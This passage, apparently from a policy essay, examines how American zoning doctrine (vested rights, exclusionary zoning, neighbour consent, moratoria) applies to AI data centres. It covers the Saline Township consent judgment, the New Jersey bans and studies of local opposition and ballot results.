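Other places protect projects from new rules at an earlier or later stage. Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, tightened its data centre rules in October 2026, but on 12 November its planning commission approved a project under the old ones because the developers had applied before the change. Henrico County, Virginia, changed its rules in 2025 without an exception for projects it had not yet approved. One developer had already spent more than $700,000 on plans for a million-square-foot campus and now needs a permit from the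 county's supervisors. Compute Law Blog's *Virginia siting rules and local moratoriums for AI data centers* noted in May 2026 that no Virginia appeal court had decided how vested rights apply to data centre projects in that position.

### A limit adopted late

If Prologis wins, Trenton will have a 250-megawatt data centre despite its 25-megawatt limit. On the same assumptions as before, that site could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 16 days if filled with H100s. The charter would still limit everyone else to 25 megawatts, which would make the same run take ten times as long and protect Prologis from local competition of its own size.

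The same thing would happen on a larger scale if the whole country adopted Trenton's limit and exempted existing sites. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle together have about 2,280 megawatts of IT power, which exceeds the combined power that 90 new data centres could use under the limit. Their owners could also keep installing better chips. The limit would still stop new sites of that size, and it would be more effective if lawmakers adopted it before the next group of large campuses got their permits. A long public debate makes it less effective, because developers then have a reason to get a permit and pour a foundation before the vote.

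Some local governments can end a zoning exemption. A building or use that was lawful before a new rule can normally continue but not expand, and some states let a local government set a date by which it must stop. Planners call this amortisation, because the owner gets time to recover the investment, and cities have used it against billboards and sex shops. Other states forbid it. For data centres, the length of the grace period would depend on whether the court considered the servers, which companies typically write off over five or six years, or the buildings and substations, which can last for decades.

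## Exclusionary zoning in its two senses

A local government that adopts a limit before anyone applies avoids most disputes over vested rights, but in some states it then faces the objection that it has shut out a lawful land use altogether. Lawyers in Michigan and Pennsylvania call this exclusionary zoning, a phrase that more often means zoning that keeps out poorer or minority residents. Developers who sue over data centre bans rely on the rule against excluding land uses, but the phrase gets much of its moral force from the history of excluding those residents.

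### Keeping people out

In 1910 Baltimore began to divide city blocks by race, and other cities soon copied it. Louisville, Kentucky, adopted an ordinance in 1914 that barred black people from moving into a house on a block where most houses had white occupants, and applied the reverse rule to white people. Charles Buchanan, a white estate agent, set up a test case by agreeing to sell a lot to William Warley, who led the local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. Eight of the ten houses on the block had white occupants. The contract excused Warley from buying if the law stopped him from living there, so he refused to pay and Buchanan sued. In *Buchanan v. Warley* (1917), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the ordinance. It relied mainly on Buchanan's right to sell to a willing buyer, and much less on Warley's right to live where he chose.

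Birmingham, Alabama, kept a racial zoning ordinance until a federal appeals court struck it down in 1950. Elsewhere, exclusion increasingly worked through rules that did not mention race. A single-family district keeps out anyone who can afford only a flat. A minimum lot size limits how cheap a house can be. If land costs $200,000 an acre, a quarter-acre minimum requires $50,000 of land for each house and a two-acre minimum requires $400,000. (The price per acre would probably fall under the stricter rule, but not to an eighth of $200,000.) A hundred acres would hold at most 50 houses instead of 400. As early as 1924, the trial judge in the Euclid case wrote that the ordinance's real effect was to "classify the population and segregate them according to their income". He ruled against the village, but the Supreme Court reversed him.

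*Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corporation* (1977) made such rules hard to challenge under the federal Constitution. Arlington Heights, a suburb of Chicago, had about 64,000 residents in 1970, of whom 27 were black. A non-profit developer wanted to build 190 townhouses there for low- and moderate-income people, but the village trustees voted 6 to 1 against rezoning the land from single-family use. Black people made up about 18 per cent of the Chicago area's population but 40 per cent of those eligible for the homes. The Supreme Court held that this unequal effect was not enough to make the refusal unconstitutional, and that a challenger has to prove that officials acted at least partly because of race.

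Officials rarely admit discriminatory intent, so the Court listed evidence that could reveal it: the history of the decision, a suspicious sequence of events, departures from normal procedure or the usual planning criteria, and what members said at the time. Arlington Heights had zoned the site for single-family houses since 1959 and generally used apartments as a buffer beside shops and factories, so the developer lost on the constitutional claim. The federal Fair Housing Act can cover some discriminatory effects without proof of intent. The parties eventually settled the case by agreeing on a different site.

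### Mount Laurel and the regional share

New Jersey's courts went further, under the state constitution. In the early 1970s the township of Mount Laurel allowed almost nothing but detached houses on fairly large lots. It had also zoned 4,121 acres, 29 per cent of its land, for industry, though industry used only about 100 of those acres. Industry was fiscally attractive because factories pay property tax and send no children to the schools. In 1975 the state supreme court held that a developing municipality must provide a realistic opportunity for low- and moderate-income housing, at least up to its fair share of the region's need. The court did not require proof that anyone had meant to discriminate.

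Little housing followed, so in 1983 the court added the builder's remedy. A developer who proves that a town has failed in its duty can build a project with a substantial amount of lower-income housing, unless the town shows that the project is clearly contrary to sound planning. The court suggested 20 per cent of the units as a reasonable minimum. If a region needs 10,000 affordable homes and a town's share is 2 per cent, the town has to make room for 200. Developers liked the remedy and towns hated it because supplying all 200 at that minimum would mean building 1,000 homes.

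The duty still binds New Jersey's towns. The legislature rewrote the system in 2024, and in September 2025 a state judge dismissed a challenge by several municipalities, according to Day Pitney's *Superior Court Dismisses Municipal Challenge to 2024 Fair Housing Act* (2025). Fair Share Housing Center's *Federal Judge Rejects Wealthy Towns' Attempt to Block NJ's Affordable Housing Law* reports that a federal judge later dismissed a similar suit. Mount Laurel eventually got a development of 140 affordable homes, which began opening in 2000. *Climbing Mount Laurel* (2013), by Douglas Massey and colleagues, compared the township with similar neighbours and found that the development had no effect on crime, property values or taxes.

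### What exclusion costs

Economists have measured zoning's effect on land prices by comparing the price per square foot that builders pay for a plot with permission for a house to the price homeowners pay for an extra square foot of garden. Without restrictions the two prices should be close, because owners of large lots would otherwise split them and sell a piece. In a 2021 paper on 24 American metropolitan areas, Joseph Gyourko and Jacob Krimmel estimated the gap at about $400,000 per quarter-acre in San Francisco and between $150,000 and $200,000 in Los Angeles, New York and Seattle. In many other cities it was small.

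Evidence from reforms is more mixed. Auckland, New Zealand, allowed denser housing on about three-quarters of its residential land in 2016. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips estimated in 2023 that this led to permits for roughly 22,000 extra homes in five years, about 4 per cent of the city's housing stock. Greenaway-McGrevy later estimated that rents were roughly a quarter lower than they would have been without the change. Cameron Murray and Tim Helm dispute the construction estimate, arguing that much of the building would have happened anyway. American reforms have mostly been smaller. A 2023 Urban Institute study of more than a thousand cities, by Christina Stacy and colleagues, found that loosening restrictions raised housing supply by only 0.8 per cent within three to nine years, with no clear fall in rents.

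The evidence for the large national estimates is weaker. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti calculated in 2019 that housing constraints had lowered American economic growth between 1964 and 2009 by 36 per cent, because workers could not afford to move to the most productive cities. Bryan Caplan found that an arithmetic error had made them understate the gains implied by their own model. Brian Greaney then found more basic errors in how they applied the model, and concluded that correcting them removes most of the effect. In 2025 Schuyler Louie, John Mondragon and Johannes Wieland questioned an assumption behind much of this literature. They found that when incomes rise, house prices and the number of homes grow by about the same amount in supposedly constrained cities as in supposedly unconstrained ones. One weakness of their test is that high housing costs can raise a city's average income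 by driving out poorer people.

Matthew Resseger compared city blocks on either side of zoning boundaries in Massachusetts. The black share of the population was about 3.4 percentage points higher on blocks that allowed multi-family housing than on single-family blocks across the line, and the Hispanic share was about 5.8 points higher. Michael Lens and Paavo Monkkonen (2016) found that metropolitan areas with tighter density limits had more segregation by income, mainly because the rich lived apart. Their result is a correlation, but together with the boundary evidence it makes a good case that density rules help sort people by race and income. There is also strong evidence that zoning raises prices in the most restricted cities, but nobody has a reliable figure for the cost to the whole economy.

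### Room for every lawful use

Pennsylvania's courts developed the other meaning of exclusionary zoning in cases about both homes and businesses. In *Exton Quarries* (1967), the state supreme court struck down a township's total ban on quarries. It reasoned that ordinary zoning is fair because it gives each activity a place somewhere in the community, which a total ban does not do. In *Girsh Appeal* (1970), it ruled against a township that had not provided for apartments. Once an owner proves total exclusion, the municipality has to justify it, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Pennsylvania lawyers also recognise *de facto* exclusion, where a code lists a use but its other rules leave nowhere to put it.

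Michigan's zoning statute has a similar rule. A local government may not totally prohibit a land use if there is a "demonstrated need" for it in that community or the surrounding area, unless the community has no suitable location for it or the use is unlawful. Euclid's original ordinance, which banned one class of uses from the entire village, would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge in Michigan today than it was in Ohio in 1926.

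These rules don't require a town to approve every application. A township with one realistic quarry site can normally refuse quarries elsewhere. Problems arise when a use is too new to appear in the code, or when a rural township has never had any industrial land.

### Saline Township

Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, Michigan, has 2,277 residents. In 2025 a developer called Related Digital proposed a data-centre campus for Oracle and OpenAI on 250 acres of a 575-acre tract of farmland. It chose the tract largely because high-voltage lines with spare capacity already crossed it. On 10 September the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning the tract. Jennifer Zink, the treasurer, said that the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that the fire service was not ready for it. Planet Detroit reported that she also argued that demand for data centres was regional, with none specific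 to the township.

Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later. In their complaint, excerpted by The Sun Times News, they claimed that the township had engaged in exclusionary zoning, that the refusal was arbitrary under its own ordinance and state law, and that it denied the owners due process. The township was in an awkward position because its code included an industrial district, but it had never assigned any parcel to that district, and neither did its plan for future land use. Zink's argument about regional demand probably helped the developer. David Landry, the lawyer who would have defended the township in court, told residents that need in the surrounding area counted too, and that the area could reasonably include all of Washtenaw County.

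Attorneys also warned that the developer could add a claim for damages, and residents heard about a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community in a zoning dispute. At the start of October, after more than two hours in closed session, the board approved a settlement with only the township supervisor opposed, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. On 15 October the court entered the settlement as a consent judgment, which gave it the force of a court order. No judge ruled on whether the refusal had been exclusionary.

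Planet Detroit reported that the developer agreed to pay $8 million for area fire services, $4 million for preserving farmland and $2 million for a community fund. ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* gives the same $14 million total. Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026) gives the figure as $10 million, which would match the other reports if it left out the farmland fund. The judgment also caps noise at 55 decibels, forbids the use of water for cooling, keeps about 200 acres as farmland, wetland and open space, and provides money to eventually dismantle the site. Fred Lucas, the township's attorney, called the deal "the lesser of two evils" and hoped that having one industrial site would protect the township from another such lawsuit.

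Kathryn Haushalter, who lives 256 yards from the site, tried to reopen the case. She alleged in December that the board had voted on the settlement in secret (Planet Detroit, 2025). The minutes did suggest this, but the township blamed a clerical error. On 20 February 2026 Judge Julia Owdziej refused to let her intervene, saying that the case was closed, that the request came months too late, and that video showed the board voting in public. By then the developers had paid the electricity company a non-refundable $40 million deposit and ordered $2 billion of equipment, according to their lawyer in Planet Detroit. Haushalter asked the judge to reconsider, arguing among other things that Michigan precedent allows people to intervene after judgment (Sheldon, 2026, *Saline Twp. Resident Appeals Denial Of Her Suit To Intervene*).

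On 14 January the board reclassified the land as industrial on its zoning map, believing the court had ordered this. It later corrected the map by restoring the agricultural label, because the consent judgment allowed the data centre whatever the map showed. Opponents thus lost another way to challenge the project, since there was no longer a rezoning to put to a referendum.

Construction formally began in June 2026, by which time the stated cost had risen from $7 billion to $16 billion (Obando 2026, *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*). In July the board unanimously approved a property tax break, as the consent judgment required (Lee 2026, *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement*). Oracle had asked for a 50 per cent cut for 12 years on a project it now valued at $43 billion. The board instead applied the cut to the settlement's figure of $4.8 billion, and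 it can reclaim the money if Oracle breaks certain promises. One resident has asked the State Tax Commission to intervene, arguing that the township skipped required steps (Michigan Advance 2026, *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break*).

### The New Jersey bans

New Jersey towns do not generally have to make room for every lawful business. In *Duffcon Concrete Products v. Cresskill* (1949), the state supreme court let Cresskill, a small residential borough, exclude heavy industry, partly because the surrounding region had better places for it. Cresskill has now banned or restricted data centres, as have other towns in the state. Hayes (2026), in *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers*, counted more than 25 bans in early August. By 28 October, ANJEC, an environmental group that encourages such measures, listed 122 bans or restrictions in its *AI Data Centers* tracker, in a state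 with 564 municipalities.

Andover Township had spent years preparing to allow a data centre, and its mayor, Tom Walsh, expected payments of about $5 million a year for 30 years. After an angry public meeting on 7 May 2026, the township committee introduced a complete ban at a special meeting five days later and passed it unanimously on 28 May. Walsh told Hayes that no amount of money was worth dividing the town. The developer, National Land Developers, sued in July. According to the Township Journal, the company alleges that the land use board gave the ban only a "perfunctory" review before finding it consistent with a master plan that had recently favoured data centres.

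The township replied that the developer had no standing, since its agreement to buy the land had lapsed and the owner wanted to build warehouses. It also argued that nobody had formally served the complaint. Neither argument depended on the merits of the ban. InsiderNJ's *A Rocky Date with Data in Andover* gave 7 October as the date for a hearing on dismissal, and no ruling seems to have been reported since. On 2 December, *NJ mayor called data center bans 'irresponsible'* (Hayes, 2026) named Monroe and Montgomery as towns then facing developers' lawsuits, but not Andover, so the case may be over.

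Monroe added data centres to the permitted uses on one site in March 2025. Its planning board approved two warehouses there in January 2026, and on 8 April the developer, Hexa Builders, applied to turn one into a data centre. The council introduced a township-wide ban the same day. McKillop (2026), in *New Jersey Data Center Bans Draw a Second Developer Lawsuit*, notes that the ordinance makes it an offence even to apply for approval of a data centre, which by itself invites a challenge. Hexa is suing for more than $300 million. One of its twenty claims is that a total ban on facilities for electronic communication burdens free speech, a broader version of the argument an AI developer might make against a limit on training. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, filed a brief against that claim in November, arguing that building a data centre is not expression. Hexa seems unlikely to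 win on this ground, since the same reasoning would cover a printing works or a telephone exchange.

Both senses of exclusion apply to one site in Montgomery. The township included a former corporate campus in its affordable housing plan, then asked a judge in December 2025 to remove the site. Preston (2026) reported that the prospective developer sued the planning board in January for refusing to hear its redevelopment proposal. According to The Montgomery News, the township banned data centres in June, and the developer sued again at the end of July.

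The mayor of Mount Laurel has refused to adopt a ban on data centres, saying that towns "technically cannot ban specific types of industry". *Duffcon* suggests that this is too strong. Beth McManus, a planner who advises New Jersey towns, told Hayes that a ban does not automatically lead to litigation, but that a town could lose if sued over a ban it passed without first studying why data centres are unsuitable.

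### A family and a firm

The case against exclusionary housing rules starts with the harm to the people they keep out. Where a family lives affects which schools its children attend and which jobs the parents can reach, and a family that can't afford any town near its work has no good substitute. An AI company refused by Saline can build elsewhere, and its customers will probably never know where it trained the model. AI developers also don't need the kind of protection from a hostile majority that black residents of Louisville needed.

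The landowners are a better comparison, because the Saline plaintiffs included farming families who wanted to sell, and *Buchanan* formally protected a seller. But nine years after *Buchanan*, the Court allowed Euclid to take away most of the value of Ambler's land, so the right to sell to the highest bidder can't fully explain the earlier decision. Louisville's ordinance was intolerable because it refused the buyer on account of his race.

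The burdens also fall on different people. When a suburb keeps out apartments, it mostly harms outsiders, who face higher rents and longer journeys to work, while existing homeowners may gain. A township that keeps out a data centre spares its residents the noise but gives up a lot of money. Related Digital said its campus would bring Saline at least $1.6 million a year through 2039 and area schools $8 million a year. That makes the refusal look less selfish than large-lot zoning, although it also shifts the noise to whichever place gets the campus instead.

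The analogy is weakest on regional need. People have to live within reach of their work, so a housing region is real, and planners can estimate how many homes it lacks. Washtenaw County has no comparable need for a frontier training cluster. It may need some computing nearby for its hospitals or for services that can't tolerate delay, but a model trained in Texas is just as useful in Ann Arbor. The transmission lines across the Saline tract show that the site was suitable, but not that the region needed a campus. If a court accepted a developer's wish to build as proof of need, every township with good power lines would have to accept a campus.

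Planners also cannot divide clusters into fair shares as they do housing. Twenty towns can take 50 homes each, but splitting a one-gigawatt campus among them would create twenty 50-megawatt sites, with more neighbours living beside cooling fans and more places for inspectors to watch. People who want clusters concentrated in a few guarded places would have to oppose a fair-share rule, even if they thought it fair.

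The same mismatch appears in Mount Laurel's builder's remedy, which gives a housing developer its permit only if it builds homes for the people the town excluded. A data centre developer that won an exclusion case would owe the public nothing beyond what the town could negotiate, so the court would reward the private lawsuit without securing the public benefit.

### Why a training limit is vulnerable

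The doctrine applies whether or not the analogy is good, because courts built it around lawful uses of land, not only people who need homes. Suppose a Michigan township banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer would argue that such training is lawful, that the ordinance bans it entirely, that the surrounding area needs it, and that the township has a suitable site. In a place like Saline, the developer could prove everything except the need fairly easily.

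A narrow limit on frontier training might be harder to defend in court than a broad limit on data centres. If the code treats frontier training as a separate use, the township has banned that use completely. If the code treats all data centres as one use and limits each to 25 megawatts, the township can argue that it allows data centres and regulates only their size. A developer could still call this a total ban on large campuses, and the result might depend on how the court described the use. The township would therefore have a legal reason to write the broad definition, even though the narrow one is closer to the risk it cares about.

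The township's justification would also be weak if it rested on what the model could do. A quarry ban keeps dust and lorries away from the people who voted for it, but people who banned training would still be exposed to the same model if it were trained elsewhere. To defend the limit, the township would need to cite local effects such as noise or strain on the grid, and a court could then ask why conditions like those in the Saline settlement would not deal with them. Those conditions cover noise, water and land but not computation. Under the earlier assumptions, a 1.4-gigawatt campus, the size planned at Saline, could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in under three days if filled with H100s.

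Townships can reduce the danger by mapping one realistic site for large data centres before anyone applies. Pennsylvania also lets municipalities that plan together provide for a use somewhere in their joint area instead of in each municipality. Both approaches protect the quiet parts of a township but guarantee that a training cluster has somewhere to go. Michigan's law makes an exception for unlawful uses, so a state or national ban on certain training would remove the problem, but then the local limit would hardly be needed.

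### Bans under another name

Local governments learned from large-lot zoning that they could exclude people without saying so, and the practice continues. WHYY's *New Hanover Township is accused of blocking housing development* describes a federal lawsuit in which developers allege that the Pennsylvania township delayed a large project to keep its minority population from growing. Whether or not the allegation is true, delay is a plausible way to exclude people, because each request for another study looks reasonable on its own.

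A council worried about AI could do the same with water reports. Courts would find this hard to police, since the *Arlington Heights* evidence of motive matters most when the hidden purpose is unconstitutional, and fear of advanced AI is not an unconstitutional purpose. Monroe and Andover did show some of the warning signs on that list. Both drafted operating standards for data centres, dropped them after public anger, and replaced them with a ban within weeks. That could mean the decision was arbitrary, but it could equally mean that elected officials had listened. The larger objection to pretext is practical, because even after the company has resolved the water concerns, the people who feared the model have still not had their argument heard.

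Indirect bans work almost the same way on data centres as on housing. A 500-foot setback on one-acre lots excludes data centres just as a two-acre minimum excludes modest houses, and in both cases officials can deny that they have banned anything. Pennsylvania's concept of *de facto* exclusion is useful even to people who want strict limits, because courts applying it look at how much land a rule leaves for a use rather than at the rule's wording.

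Mount Laurel's fair share was meant to solve another problem, in which every town refuses to host something the region needs. Suppose ten towns need a sewage plant that is worth $20 million a year to them, shared equally, but costs its host $5 million a year in smells and lost property value. Each town gains $2 million a year wherever the plant goes, so the host ends up $3 million worse off. Every town refuses, and together they lose a net $15 million a year. In Burlington County, which includes Mount Laurel, 14 of the 40 municipalities had already banned or restricted data centres by late October, and none of them had to consider where the region's computing should go.

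For frontier training, however, the overall effect might be the reverse. Most of the benefits and nearly all of the dangers of a new model fall outside any ten towns, so their joint refusal could be a mistake or a public service, depending on the model. Zoning offers no way to tell which, but it does affect where the cluster goes if it must be built somewhere. When Ypsilanti Township, another community in Washtenaw County, resisted a $1.2 billion data centre planned by the University of Michigan, the university looked at an alternative site next to West Willow, a neighbourhood that Planet Detroit describes as already environmentally overburdened. Refusals can thus push a facility towards people who have had less success in keeping unwanted projects out, so that exclusion in the second sense begins to produce the same unfairness as exclusion in the first.

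## The neighbourhood veto

Neighbours can stop a data centre in two ways. A formal veto lets them decide, through a referendum or a rule that requires their consent. A practical veto leaves the decision with a board, but residents fill the hearing, demand more studies, sue, or threaten to vote members out until the board refuses or the developer gives up. The Supreme Court has limited neighbour-consent rules since 1912. Courts find it much harder to control the practical veto, because each step on its own is an ordinary use of a citizen's rights.

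### Asking the neighbours' consent

A Richmond ordinance, based on a 1908 Virginia law, required the city to fix a building line on any block if the owners of two-thirds of the property asked for one. Everyone else on the block then had to build behind the line. In *Eubank v. City of Richmond*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1912) held that this deprived non-consenting owners of their property without due process. The Court reasoned that the ordinance served the convenience of the other owners, not the public welfare.

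In *Thomas Cusack Company v. City of Chicago* (1917), the Court upheld a ban on large billboards in mostly residential blocks unless the owners of most of the street frontage agreed. It accepted evidence that billboards brought rubbish, fires and crime, so the city could have banned them outright. Unlike the neighbours in Richmond, who had created a restriction, those in Chicago could only lift one that the city had imposed for good reasons.

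In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Company v. Roberge* (1928), a trustee wanted to replace a home for the elderly poor with a larger one for about thirty people. Seattle allowed this only if the owners of two-thirds of the property within 400 feet consented in writing. The rule looked much like Chicago's, but the Court struck it down. Nobody had shown that the home would harm anyone, and the owners could refuse for selfish or arbitrary reasons, with no standard to follow and no official to review their choice.

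A city may therefore not give neighbours an unreviewable power over a harmless use, though the city can make the same decision itself. In *Gorieb v. Fox* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld building lines under an ordinance that let the city council grant exceptions. The protest rule in the Department of Commerce's model act is also safer than Seattle's, because a protest only raises the majority the board needs.

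Sangamon County's setback, which a homeowner can waive, is close to the Chicago case. The county can justify the rule by the noise, which the homeowner who signs the waiver will hear. A similar waiver for frontier training would make little sense, because if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a neighbour would have no more right than anyone else to accept that risk for everybody.

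### Homevoters

The economist William Fischel's *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001) gives a standard explanation of why neighbours go to so much trouble. Most American homeowners' largest asset is their house. They cannot spread the risk, as they could with shares, or easily insure against a decline in the neighbourhood. Schools, taxes and nearby buildings all affect the house's price, so owners follow local politics and vote to protect its value.

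Suppose a family buys a $400,000 house with $80,000 of its own money. If a new data centre cuts the house's value by 10 per cent, the family loses $40,000, half of its stake. Even if the chance of that is one in ten, a cautious family may fight harder than the expected loss of $4,000 would suggest. For this reason, Fischel proposed insuring homeowners against falls in house values as one way to soften opposition.

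His theory also predicts that some homeowners will support a data centre. Tax revenue and better schools raise house prices, so owners a few miles away, who benefit from the revenue without hearing the noise, should welcome it. Opinion in a town should then divide roughly by distance from the site.

### Who speaks at hearings

The best evidence on who uses the practical veto comes from housing. For *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Einstein, Palmer and Glick collected the minutes of planning and zoning board meetings held from 2015 to 2017 in 97 cities and towns around Boston. They recorded every public comment on projects with more than one home and matched 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers to the voter register.

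The speakers were 59 years old on average, compared with 51 for other voters. Women made up 43 per cent of speakers but 51 per cent of registered voters, and speakers voted in about twice as many elections as other people. The voter register does not show who owns a home, so Einstein and colleagues checked property records in one town, Arlington. Renters were 39 per cent of its residents but 22 per cent of its 85 speakers. Across all the towns, 63 per cent of comments opposed the project and 14.6 per cent supported it.

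Voters in the same places had been much friendlier to housing. In a 2010 referendum, 56 per cent of them chose to keep a state law that lets developers of affordable homes bypass local zoning in towns with too few such homes. In Cambridge the figure was 80 per cent, yet only 40 per cent of comments at hearings there supported new housing. The comparison is imperfect because a voter can favour affordable housing across the state but dislike the flats proposed next door.

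Age and sex did not predict which side a speaker took, so a more representative crowd, with fewer elderly men, might have been just as hostile. Einstein and colleagues put more weight on who has a reason to come. The people next to a new building have to live with its drawbacks and know about the hearing, while many of those who would live in it have not yet moved to the town.

Attendance is also biased outside Boston. Martin and Venugopal (2026) transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 Californian cities for *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*. Speakers were older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own homes than registered voters, and many more people came when land use was on the agenda. When cities stopped letting people speak remotely, fewer took part, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change. Many people are also content with the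 imbalance. For *Who Should Make Decisions?*, de Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer surveyed 13,619 people in 57 cities and found that the public preferred to hear from homeowners and longtime residents.

For data centres, the closest equivalent is *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, by Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026). They searched nearly 150,000 transcripts of local government meetings in 48 states and found 1,707 that discussed data centres. The share of meetings that mentioned them rose from less than 1 per cent in early 2023 to nearly 10 per cent by spring 2026. They then used an AI model to sort about 10,000 passages by topic, speaker and tone. Positive remarks led negative ones by nearly 25 percentage points where only officials spoke, but negative remarks led by about 60 points where the public did most of the talking.

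The model's tone labels matched the researchers' only about three-quarters of the time, though most mismatches involved neutral passages and it seldom labelled praise as criticism or vice versa. An 85-point gap would probably remain if those errors were corrected. Rauh and colleagues did not match speakers to voter records, so they cannot say whether homeowners dominated.

That omission matters less than it would for housing, because people who don't attend hearings also dislike data centres. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* surveyed more than 3,200 adults and found that 65 per cent opposed having a data centre in their area, while fewer than one in five supported it. The crowds at hearings therefore reflect public opposition, though they may exaggerate its strength.

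Local officials have noticed the opposition to data centres. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed several council members who had backed a data centre in April 2026, according to an opinion article in the Miami Herald. Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026) cites a Heatmap News count of 20 projects cancelled in the first quarter after local officials opposed them, twice the previous quarterly record.

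### Moratoria

A moratorium lets a council turn this opposition into law quickly. It halts applications for a fixed period while officials write permanent rules, and stops developers from rushing to obtain vested rights before those rules take effect. Councils get this authority from state zoning statutes or from home rule. California, for example, lets a council adopt an urgent 45-day halt by a four-fifths vote and extend it to a total of two years. Some states forbid moratoria or give local governments no power to adopt them.

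The federal Constitution gives governments considerable freedom to pause building. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), owners who could not build for 32 months argued that the ban automatically counted as a taking of their land, so the government owed them payment. The Supreme Court disagreed, though it suggested that courts should be sceptical of any moratorium longer than a year.

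Recent data center moratoriums vary in length and purpose. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium on 9 November until the end of June 2027. Marshalltown, Iowa, gave itself four months from August to write rules. Its council debated them for more than three hours in November and sent part of them back to the planning commission, with little of the four months left. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" on 10 November, four days after the mayor proposed it, although nobody had applied to build one.

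A moratorium does not necessarily stop the project that prompted it. When Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for data centres of 20 megawatts or more in March, it let two projects already in the permit process continue. Many moratoria also fail to define what they cover, which gives developers another way to avoid them.

### Restrictions and construction

Jason Miklian of the University of Oslo has made the most ambitious attempt to test whether such measures work. For *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, dated November 2026, he listed 2,191 projects and matched them by county to Bommarito's inventory of restrictions. After leaving out 14 restrictions that were still pending, he had 603 in 445 counties. Local governments adopted 534 of them in 2026.

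Of those 445 counties, 256 (57.5 per cent) had no data centre project on record, so Boise's decision to act before anyone applied is fairly typical. But counties with a recorded project were much more likely to have adopted a restriction (about 27 per cent, against 10 per cent of counties without a project). Counties without a project account for most of the restrictions because there are more than three times as many of them.

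Counties usually adopted restrictions soon after a project was announced or not at all. In an average month, about one county in a thousand adopted its first restriction. Miklian estimates that an announcement raised this monthly rate by 1.76 percentage points during the first six months, or about ten extra restrictions for every hundred counties with a new project. From the sixth month to the eleventh, the increase was 0.38 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

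In 110 cases, a county adopted a restriction within six months of a project's announcement. Builders had started work on 18 of those projects (16 per cent), compared with 370 of the other 788 (47 per cent). But 86 of the 110 were announced in 2026 and had at most ten months to start construction, while many of the others had years. When Miklian compares projects announced in the same month and adjusts for size, the gap shrinks from 31 percentage points to 7.9. The 95 per cent interval runs from 16.75 points fewer starts to 1.99 points more, so the data are compatible with no effect.

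He expected restrictions to matter most where residents had organised first, but found the reverse. Builders had started on 17 of the 71 projects where his sources recorded opposition before the restriction, but on only one of the 39 where they recorded none. This may be because a permit application gives residents something to organise against and also exempts the project from a pause on new applications. Bad data could also explain the result. Language models checked 100 records from the tracker that supplied much of the information on opposition groups, and found evidence that fully supported the named group in seven and partially supported it in ten.

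Matching by county also makes the result less clear. A city's moratorium has no force outside the city, but Miklian counts every project in the county as exposed to it. He even counts a project in Independence, Missouri, that the city expressly exempted. Developers had cancelled 24 of the 110 projects, but in ten of those cases the recorded cancellation came before the restriction, so the restriction cannot have caused it.

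The abstract makes stronger claims than the tables support. It describes a "strong proximity spillover effect" between neighbouring counties. For neighbours that share an opposition group, the estimated rise in the monthly adoption rate is 5.76 points, but this estimate is based on five cases and its interval runs from −1.22 to 12.73. The body of the paper describes this test as inconclusive. The abstract also suggests that local news helps residents win restrictions, but in the five months after the announcement month, 11 of 82 counties with documented coverage adopted one, compared with 10 of 82 without. The abstract's reference to "successful resisters" acting within six months describes when counties adopted restrictions, not whether the restrictions stopped anything.

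### The November ballots

The abstract's claim that voters rejected "all 42 data center proposals" on 3 November is loosely worded too. Voters passed 29 questions that proposed restrictions and defeated 13 that would have permitted or endorsed development. All 42 results went against data centres, with the restrictive side winning between 60.1 and 88.3 per cent of the vote.

Bonatesta (2026) gives a slightly different total in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*, written for the election website Ballotpedia. The two counts match on every pro-development measure.

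| Outcome on 3 November | Bonatesta | Miklian |
|---|---|---|
| Binding restrictions approved | 25 | 26 |
| Advisory restrictions approved | 2 | 3 |
| Binding development measures defeated | 6 | 6 |
| Advisory development measures defeated | 7 | 7 |
| Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Not counted |
| Total | 41 | 42 |

Harwood is the exception in Ballotpedia's count. Miklian leaves it out because he counts only questions specifically about data centres. Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) quotes a third total, 45, from Fortune, also with Harwood as the only exception.

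The Harwood vote was hardly an endorsement of data centres. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) explains that the measure would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings for large developments of many kinds. It would not have affected the data centre the town had already approved. Residents defeated the measure by 325 votes to 105, and its sponsors blamed the defeat on the campaign against it, according to *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026).

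The places that voted are not a random sample, because opponents put many of the measures on the ballot by collecting signatures. Even so, the results fit Fischel's theory poorly. If owners far from a site wanted the tax revenue, some of these votes should have been close. The median vote for the restrictive side was 77.2 per cent, and 29 of the 38 places that Miklian could match to presidential results had voted Republican in 2024. Voters had broader motives than protecting the value of nearby houses, perhaps worry about electricity bills or dislike of the companies.

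The rule in *Roberge* does not apply to referendums. In *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld an Ohio city's requirement that 55 per cent of voters approve any change in land use. The Court reasoned that a referendum returns power to the people as a whole, while Seattle had given that power to a few owners. Voters don't have to give reasons either, but an owner can still challenge the result as arbitrary.

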